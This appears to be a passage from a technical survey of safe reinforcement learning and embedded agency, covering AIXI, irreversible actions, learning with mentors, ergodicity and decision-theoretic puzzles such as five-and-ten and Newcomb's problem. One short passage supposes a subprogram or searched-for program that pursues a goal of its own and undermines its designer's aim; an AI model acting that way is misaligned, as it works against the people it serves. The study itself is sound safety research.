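No computer can run AIXI. To find K(ν), a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever without producing a result, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can identify all of them. The mixture is also a sum over infinitely many programs. Hutter defined a bounded version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for a limited time at every step. For l = 100 there are still about 10³⁰ programs. The search over futures adds computation that grows exponentially with the horizon.

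AIXI is therefore a definition of ideal behaviour, but it has problems even as an ideal. The guarantee covers predictions only for the actions AIXI takes, and Aslanides notes that AIXI may explore too little to become optimal in the long run. It can also perform badly if its starting weights, which depend on the computer used to measure program length, are poorly chosen. Finally, none of the environments AIXI considers contains AIXI itself.

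Aslanides built small approximations and tested them in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square gives a reward 75 per cent of the time. One agent used a model with exactly one such square, whose location it had to find. Another used a more general model in which any square might give a reward. The second agent collected less reward, partly because it kept exploring after it had found the only source. This was right under its assumptions, since finding one rewarding square gave it no information about the others.

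### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each history to one of a small number of states, sₜ = φ(hₜ). If the abstraction works, the agent can go back to counting cases and using methods for ordinary MDPs.

The tiger problem has a perfect abstraction. An agent that waits for a lead of two needs only the difference between the numbers of left and right growls since it last opened a door. This difference ranges from −2 to 2, so five states replace an unlimited number of histories. Other abstractions are the last four screens of an Atari game, treated as one observation, and the window of recent history that Golowich and colleagues use for planning.

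The strictest requirement is that the abstract states form an MDP, meaning that any two histories in the same state give the same probabilities for the next state and reward for each action. Majeed studies weaker requirements. One is that histories in the same state have the same optimal value for each action, even if they lead to different futures. Majeed shows that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges under this condition.

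Grouping histories by their values can make the number of states small in any environment. If all values lie between 0 and 1 and the designer rounds them to the nearest tenth, each action has 11 possible values, so two actions give at most 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. Ten actions give up to about 26 billion, which is one reason Majeed also studies how to break a choice among many actions into a series of two-way choices.

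Finding φ is difficult because, to group histories by their optimal values, the agent would have to know those values, which it is still trying to learn. Majeed proves what an agent can achieve once it has a suitable abstraction, but offers only first ideas for learning one from experience. Candidate abstractions are also hard to test, because one that omits an important detail may predict well until that detail matters.

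Another problem for a general-purpose agent is that an abstraction may suit one goal but not another. The five-state count is all the agent needs to open the right door. If its next task is to report whether the tiger has favoured the left door over the past hundred rounds, the count is useless, because the agent discarded that information every time it opened a door.

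## Irreversible actions and learning without resets

An agent can often collect useful information again after discarding it, but it can't try again after driving off a cliff. Most of the learning guarantees so far depend on trying every action, which is safe only if no action does permanent harm.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to one choice between two actions. One action leads to "Heaven", where the agent earns 1 in every later step, and the other leads to "Hell", where it always earns 0. The agent can't know beforehand which is which.

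Suppose action 1 leads to Heaven in world A, and action 2 leads there in world B. The choice itself earns nothing. If a policy picks action 1 with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is

(1 − p)(T − 1) in world A, and p(T − 1) in world B

The two numbers add up to T − 1 for any p, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. No policy can therefore guarantee less regret than a coin toss. The adversary that punishes a learner forever for its first action causes the same regret, but it has to know the learner's algorithm, whereas the two worlds here can be specified without knowing anything about the agent.

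Adding a safe third option reduces the regret only a little. If the agent could also wait and earn 0.6 per step, waiting forever would give it a regret of 0.4 per step in both worlds, compared with an average of 0.5 from gambling on one of the two actions. The regret therefore still grows in proportion to T.

### How theory gets round the problem

Resets are the most common solution. If the environment returns to its starting state every 100 steps, an agent that chooses Hell loses 99, then chooses correctly after every reset. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that someone has to provide these resets. A robot learning to close a door needs a person to reopen it after each attempt, unless the robot also learns to open it. Typical benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which gives a robot a few seconds to a few minutes on its own. If a person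 stepped in only every few hours or days, resets would be 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps apart. In simulated tests, both standard algorithms and ones designed to work without resets did badly as resets became rarer, and often got stuck.

Another solution is to assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) gives a weaker condition, value-stability, that is not defined in terms of states. Suppose one agent takes k actions, possibly all bad, and then learns what the environment is, while another acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first agent can earn as much reward as the second from then on, apart from a loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows.

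Ryabko and Hutter's example is an endless row of slot machines. The gambler can move up one machine at a time or jump back to the first. In general, no POMDP with finitely many states describes this environment. It is still value-stable, because a good policy can move up the row very slowly. After 10,000 wasted steps, the gambler needs only about 100 more to catch up with that policy.

For any list of value-stable environments, even an infinite one, Ryabko and Hutter construct a single policy that reaches the best long-run average reward in each of them. The policy acts as if it were in the first environment on the list that fits its history. Occasionally it tests whether it is in another one where it could earn more reward, and these tests get longer over time.

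The condition on the loss is necessary. Suppose action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives 0, except that in some environments it starts to give 2 once the agent has chosen it more times in a row than it has chosen a in total. No mistake is permanent here, but after 1,000 choices of a, the agent needs 1,001 consecutive choices of b to test whether b's reward will rise. If it never rises, an agent that keeps testing repeatedly brings its average reward down to about 1/2, when it could have had 1. If the agent stops testing, it misses the reward of 2 in some of the other environments.

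### Why an agent in a trap counts as optimal

The remaining solution changes the standard of success, by comparing the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. Let V*(hₜ) be the highest value that any policy can reach after history hₜ, and V(hₜ) the value of the agent's own policy, both on the same scale as a single reward between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program can describe,

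V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A gambler who knows which of two levers is better, but still pulls the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, meets only the weak standard. This gambler pulls the worse lever only 20 times in the first million steps, but never stops pulling it entirely.

In Hell, every policy earns 0, so V* and V are both 0 and the gap between them is zero. The agent is now optimal by either standard, although its regret compared with an agent in Heaven is T − 1.

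### Curiosity and destruction

Even meeting this lenient standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible.

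The proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried a course of action n times with poor results and is about to give up on it for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give maximal rewards forever once the agent tried again. The agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, including this one, so it has to make another attempt. The same argument applies after n + 1 attempts.

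If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001, this upper bound is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000.

The theorem assumes "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment. An agent that already expected nearly maximal rewards for ever would have no reason to look for anything better. Cohen and colleagues add that the theorem's conclusion held for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time even without this assumption. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result: the dangerous opportunities may continue but must become rare.

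Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, since the theorem covers every event. A reader could take it to mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. The word would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself in the first place. But a person or an autopilot that could no longer cause its own destruction would have lost most of its ordinary abilities.

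The word makes some harmless cases sound bad. A fence around a cliff also makes driving off it inaccessible, and the robot loses little. But the theorem applies to each event separately, so the designer would need a safeguard against every disaster the agent could bring about.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small Bayesian agent whose discount factor is 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, but with probability 1/2 that time never comes. At the start, testing the uncertain action once is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for ignoring it. If a test at step 100 gives 0, the probability that the action will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again and won't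 find out if it starts giving 1 at step 200.

### An adviser who avoids traps

People learn about many dangers from others who already know about them, without trying them. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent the extra action of letting an adviser choose. The agent then sees what the adviser did and what happened next.

In every state, the adviser must avoid any action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability. It may otherwise choose badly. In a bandit, where no lever does lasting damage, an adviser who pulls levers at random meets both conditions.

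The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an MDP and how the adviser behaves in it. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. In Heaven or Hell, each action is a trap in one of the two worlds, so the agent lets the adviser choose the first action, which leads to Heaven.

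Unlike asymptotic optimality, Kosoy's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from the first step onward. For discount factors γ close to 1, regret per step is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1/(1 − γ), a measure of how far ahead the agent looks, grows 10,000-fold, the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth and the agent delegates about ten times as many decisions.

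The adviser therefore only has to know which actions to avoid, and the agent can work out the rest. The method requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Doubling the length of the list nearly triples the regret bound.

### An agent that defers when it expects to learn

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, considers every environment that a computer program can describe, as AIXI does, rather than a finite list. It also keeps a set of policies its mentor might be following. Mentee lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from watching. When the mentor isn't acting, Mentee takes whatever action looks best under its current beliefs.

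Mentee starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a limited amount of information. The probability that it defers to the mentor therefore goes to zero. In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

This comparison again starts from Mentee's current position, so the guarantee would still hold if Mentee were in a trap, where the mentor would do no better. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while doing what it wrongly believes is best. Mentee is also an ideal that a computer can only approximate.

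One experiment tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. Each square had a one-in-five chance of being a trap, which gave −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The test favoured Mentee, because the agent knew in advance what kinds of square existed and the mentor knew where every trap was.

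A mentor for Mentee must reliably avoid whatever the designer fears, so a surgical robot needs a surgeon as its mentor and an autopilot needs a pilot. The mentor can avoid some dangers without recognising them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a person may never carry out some complicated and disastrous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar. By contrast, a supervisor who only vetoes bad actions would have to recognise the danger when the agent proposed it.

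### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Having a mentor is not enough to prevent catastrophe if the agent can't tell when to ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn with ordinary online learning methods.

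The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues builds on this result to guarantee high reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. It defines regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows their own policy, so an agent in Hell can have high regret even if it acts optimally there. The main assumption, local generalisation, is that if the mentor took some action in state s′, then taking it in state s is worse than the mentor's own choice in s by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′.

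The proof turns an ordinary online learning algorithm into the final one in three steps, called reductions:

1. **From full feedback to occasional questions.** The original algorithm predicts the mentor's action and finds out the right answer every time. The new one asks in only k of the T rounds on average, chosen at random, and learns from those. The bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of about T/k.
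2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** The agent now also asks whenever it is further than a distance ε from every state where such a question showed the mentor taking the action it is about to take. Any remaining mistake happens close to a state where that action was the mentor's choice, so it adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The algorithm stays the same. If its total extra chance of catastrophe is at most c for every danger that fits the assumptions, its regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1)c.

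The third step works because the algorithm never uses rewards, so one guarantee covers every way its states could drift from the mentor's. Such a drift can reduce the reward by at most about one unit in each remaining step.

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, L is 1 and T is a million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the paper's settings give k ≈ 32,000 and ε = 0.001. The agent makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.032. Multiplying by a million steps gives a regret of at most about 32,000, or 3.2 per cent of the maximum reward.

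If describing a state takes n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

The exponent is always below 1, so both eventually become negligible per step. This takes much longer as n increases because of the curse of dimensionality, since the number of examples the agent needs to have one close to every state grows exponentially with n.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Exponent | Regret per step after a million steps | Increase in T that halves it |
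|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 4 million times |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

The table also leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the trend is meaningful. A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest a set of examples collected in advance could improve the bounds considerably. They also assume that the agent measures distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has built.

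The agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as this mentor, which may be far from optimal. If the mentor falls into traps, the agent may too. Kosoy's adviser must satisfy a stricter condition about traps, which allows the agent to approach the best possible reward.

All three methods need a mentor who can act sensibly in whatever situation the agent reaches. A hospital can find a surgeon to supervise a surgical robot, but there may be no one who knows which actions are safe for a general-purpose agent in a situation nobody has foreseen.

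### Abstaining without a mentor

An agent without a mentor sometimes has the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a contextual bandit with two actions. The agent can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means following an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work on one familiar type of input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

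An agent that commits in the first round without looking at the input can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But a cautious agent can also have high regret if every input is far away. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T, and committing there gives a reward of either 1 or 1 − LT. An agent that never commits may miss a total reward of T, while an agent that commits wrongly even once loses LT − 1. As in Heaven or Hell, regret must grow in proportion to T.

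Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. The agent therefore makes mistakes, but the radius limits how much each one loses. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 no single commitment loses much more than 14.

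If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is at most of order

T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) + T × (share of inputs outside the trusted region)

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions. The second term is the price of caution. Abstaining teaches the agent nothing about what committing would have paid, so it never discovers that a distant region was safe. Even when mistakes do no lasting harm, an agent can't abstain its way to perfection. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that in some prediction problems any learner must make on the order of √T mistakes or √T needless abstentions.

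The designer has to supply the knowledge that a mentor would otherwise provide: a policy that already works somewhere, a value for L, and a way of doing nothing that is always safe. A program that sorts X-rays can pass a difficult one to a doctor, but a car in the fast lane can't safely stop. Liaw and Plaut also note that their model has no true traps, such as Hell, which an agent can never leave. In their model, any given loss becomes negligible if the agent runs for long enough.

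### One agent and the average of many

The usual objective, expected reward, averages over all the futures an agent might have, but an agent that cannot reset experiences only one of them. The difference can matter a great deal, as in a repeated bet where each flip of a fair coin either increases a player's entire wealth by 50 per cent or reduces it by 40 per cent.

One round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 on average, so average wealth over many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, in either order, as with Cover's investor, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

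After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent have more than they started with. More than half of the average comes from the roughly one player in 60,000 who wins at least 71 rounds.

A process is ergodic if the average over time for a single run equals the average over many runs. This bet is not ergodic. Some researchers also call communicating MDPs ergodic, in a related sense. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show that in a finite MDP the two averages agree in the long run if the agent's policy eventually leads it to the same set of states wherever it starts, without locking it into a fixed cycle. Traps can break this condition because some runs end up in them and others do not.

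One example is a delivery robot that earns 90 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one. Each trip on the direct route carries a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route still has the higher average for a single trip, at about 89 points. But only 37 per cent of robots that always take it survive 100 trips, and fewer than 1 per cent survive 500.

Maximizing expected reward gives the right choice here if the horizon is long enough. A robot that always takes the direct route can expect about 8,910 points over its lifetime. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total. A myopic agent chooses wrongly because it compares only single trips.

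In the coin-toss game, a longer horizon makes things worse, because the gap between average and typical wealth keeps growing. An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round, while one that maximises expected log wealth stakes a quarter of its wealth, which makes typical wealth grow by about 0.6 per cent a round. Staking half keeps typical wealth level. Expected wealth would be a sensible goal for a thousand players who made independent bets and shared their money equally after every round, since each would then gain close to 5 per cent a round, but a single agent has nobody to share with.

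Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with the standard PPO algorithm on this game ended up with less than they started with. Maximising average reward per step over an infinite run doesn't solve the problem, because it still takes an expected value first and so leads the agent to stake everything.

They review three remedies, each of which produced a winning policy:

- The agent learns a transformation of its total reward, similar to taking logarithms, and maximises the expected changes in the transformed total.
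- The objective includes an estimate of the growth rate along a single run, based on the geometric mean of recent results.
- Training runs over many rounds in a row, so that the agent sees how its gains and losses compound.

So far, researchers have tried these methods only on simple problems, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. The transformation depends only on the total reward, though in more complex problems it might have to vary with the state and action. The geometric-mean method works only with a limited set of discrete actions. Researchers also still lack a good measure of how far a problem is from being ergodic, so a designer can't easily tell when the average over many training runs will be misleading.

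## Agents that are part of their environment

The delivery robot in the previous example is a physical object that someone can destroy, but the model of its choices treats it as separate from the streets it drives through. Every earlier model also separates the agent from the world, and only actions, observations and rewards pass between them. In these models, nothing in the world can change how the agent works out its next action.

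Real robots break the rule that an agent and its environment interact only through the action and observation channels. A power cut can erase a robot's memory, its motors warm the air around its sensors, and a competitor who obtains its code can predict its route.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only by pressing buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, which gives her four problems that Alexei doesn't have.

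Alexei is playing a video game, so his options are the buttons on his controller. Emmy has no such list because she is part of the world she acts in. Her action is a fact about that world, and only one action will ever happen, so it is unclear what the alternatives are. If the world also contains a copy of her, it is unclear whether she is choosing for one body or two.

Emmy is also smaller than the world, so she can't store an exact model of it. An exact model would have to include Emmy, and therefore the model itself.

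She can also change herself or build a successor, and she then has to trust an agent whose decisions she can't predict in detail. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways formal models of such trust fail. Agents that trust their later selves because they trust their own proofs become inconsistent, while those that do so without any reason can put off a task forever, because they always expect to do it later.

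Finally, Emmy consists of parts that may work against each other. If she sets up a subprogram to raise money for a larger goal, it may propose plans that raise the money but ruin the goal. She may also create a conflicting subprogram by accident, if she searches through a large set of programs and picks one that happens to pursue a goal of its own.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own action can get even a trivial choice wrong. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and that it will get whichever note it takes.

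The program looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5. The culprit is this statement, P:

*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

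The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it knows its own program.
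4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The claim about the $10 is true only because the agent believes it and so does not take the $10.

A different program could search for short proofs first and take whichever note they imply is better. It would take the $10 here, because a very short proof shows that each note is worth its face value. But in an environment that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious.

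Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't take the action. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the fraction is defined but can still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to end badly because a damaged agent would have other problems, so it keeps turning left even if the road on the right is better.

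An agent that sometimes acts at random gets real evidence about its alternatives, provided it cannot predict when it will do so. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Even unpredictable random actions may give misleading evidence. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. One random theft may have no consequences, because nobody could have foreseen it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who was consistently willing to steal.

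### Environments that respond to the policy

The interviewer responds to the applicant's policy, including what the applicant would do in situations that never arise. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) model such cases in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* with a Newcomblike decision process, an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy π as well as on the state and action, so that p(s′ | s, a) becomes p(s′ | s, a, π).

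A self-driving car is a practical example. If other drivers know it always gives way, they cut in front of it. A trial in which the car switched at random between careful and aggressive driving would miss this effect, because the other drivers wouldn't know which style to expect on a given day.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Bell and colleagues' version, a transparent box contains 5 and an opaque box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who knows the agent's policy has already put the 10 in the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing.

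| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so always one-boxing is best. The environment is passive by the definition used so far, because the contents of the box don't depend on past actions. External regret still ranks the policies in the wrong order. Over repeated rounds, a constant two-boxer has no external regret on the recorded contents, but a policy regret of 5 per round.

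Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value. They proved that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that have the highest value when the learner follows that policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually notice the better action and move towards it. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so a learner that keeps exploring and settles gets 5 when it could have had 10 by one-boxing. The theorem does not rule out one-boxing for a learner that stops exploring, since it may never find out that two-boxing would have yielded 15.

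Some learners never converge on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who knows the agent's policy, goes where he expects to find the agent. Surviving is worth 10. Always choosing the same city earns 0, while tossing a coin earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't converge to a coin toss. Learners whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their value estimates can sometimes learn to mix their actions, but Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these fail to converge.

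An agent can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by comparing whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their version, the transparent box holds 1, the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the predictor is right with probability α. One-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy, but they had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

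The policy can also matter after the agent has received private information. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. With a low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high. Her average loss is 50 cents if she shows low cards and 25 cents if she never shows her card. The right action with a low card therefore depends on what Alice would have done with a high one.

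Updateless decision theory tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, which gives the right answer in both the card game and Newcomb's problem. Demski and Garrabrant object that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which a general-purpose agent cannot do.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing how well an agent copes with this kind of problem by running it through many environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

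### A model that has to fit inside the world

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, and most guarantees about its actions require the true environment to be on that list. This condition is called realizability or, in game theory, a grain of truth. Even if the true environment is not on AIXI's list, its predictions remain almost as good as those of the best program that is. But its beliefs may then swing between hypotheses forever. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. A world that contains a second AIXI is never on the list, because no computer program can reproduce what AIXI does.

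A longer list doesn't always help. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone trying to map an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something else, so no map can be right, however detailed it is.

An agent that can't include the truth among its hypotheses could instead prepare for the worst. Aryal and colleagues' agent follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory that averages over hypotheses only where the agent has grounds for assigning probabilities, and otherwise assumes the worst case. They tested it on a bandit whose better lever, in "risky" worlds, occasionally produced a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that assumed only 1 per cent were had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to more regret when 99 per cent of worlds were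 safe, with a median of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried the most direct way to put AIXI inside its own model. AIXI's hypotheses describe how percepts (observations and rewards) follow from actions, but not where the actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as one sequence, as if a single program had produced both. The agent's own actions therefore count as evidence about which program that is.

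Judging hypotheses by how well they predict actions as well as percepts can distort what the agent learns about the environment. Suppose one hypothesis treats the actions as coin tosses and correctly predicts that each percept copies the action before it. Another gives each actual action a probability of 0.9 but each actual percept only 0.6. AIXI would judge them by the percepts alone and soon drop the second. Joint AIXI multiplies the action and percept probabilities, which gives 0.5 per step for the correct hypothesis and 0.54 for the other. After 100 steps, the weight of the worse model of the environment has grown by a factor of about 2,200 relative to the correct one. This cannot go on forever if the actions follow a pattern that some program can compute, because the full list of hypotheses also includes one that combines accurate action predictions with the correct percept predictions.

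Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns that the percept copies the action. The probability joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero, while the probability AIXI gives to it stays above a fixed positive number.

They also found a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to environments with chance events is an open question. It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, while joint AIXI chooses its own and might never produce the harmful sequence.

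### Universes and self-prediction

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also let an agent predict its own actions, but they make sure that the truth is among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts. The agent updates its weights twice per step, after its own action and after the percept. Its prediction of the next percept is

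ρ(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σ w(λ | hₜ, aₜ) λ(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

In AIXI's formula, the weights depend only on hₜ. Here they also depend on aₜ, so when the agent evaluates an action, it considers what taking that action would reveal about the universe it is in.

This matters when the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against what may be a copy of itself. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to universes where the other player runs the same program and makes the same choice, and 0.1 to universes where the other player tosses a coin. The other player then matches the agent's choice with probability 0.95. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperation has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and defection has one of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. The agent should cooperate whenever the probability of matching choices is above 5/7.

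Under causal decision theory, this calculation is wrong because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's. The chance that the other player cooperates should stay the same whatever the agent does, so defection always earns more. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this view suits an agent acting from outside the universe, but that an agent inside it would be ignoring real evidence. Aryal and colleagues object that decisions based on such evidence misrepresent causes and can be mistaken in similar problems. Both sides agree about the payoffs and probabilities, so more facts about the game would not resolve their disagreement.

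The theory requires the agent to give every possible history and action a probability above zero, which avoids the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem. It also requires the true universe to have a positive weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this second condition, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of its own actions.

The second condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and adding the agent to its own list of hypotheses changes how it behaves. An earlier solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it, but if the oracle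 answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and there is no contradiction. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such oracles to define agents that can have accurate beliefs about one another. If these agents explore in a suitable way, their strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain much by changing only its own strategy.

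Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles also work for universes, and they add their own device, which answers questions about the agent's predictions. Both devices are uncomputable. All the agents in a universe must also share the same device, so they partly agree about each other from the start.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee good choices. Suppose an agent facing the $5 and $10 notes gives a weight of 98.9 per cent to universes where it takes the $5 and gets $5, 1 per cent to those where it takes the $10 and gets nothing, and 0.1 per cent to those where it takes the $10 and gets $10. It would expect only 10 × 0.1/1.1, or about 91 cents, from taking the $10, so it takes the $5 in every round, and its predictions about what it will do and receive come true. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make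 exactly that policy look best. More exploration could correct such beliefs, but it brings back the danger of irreversible harm.

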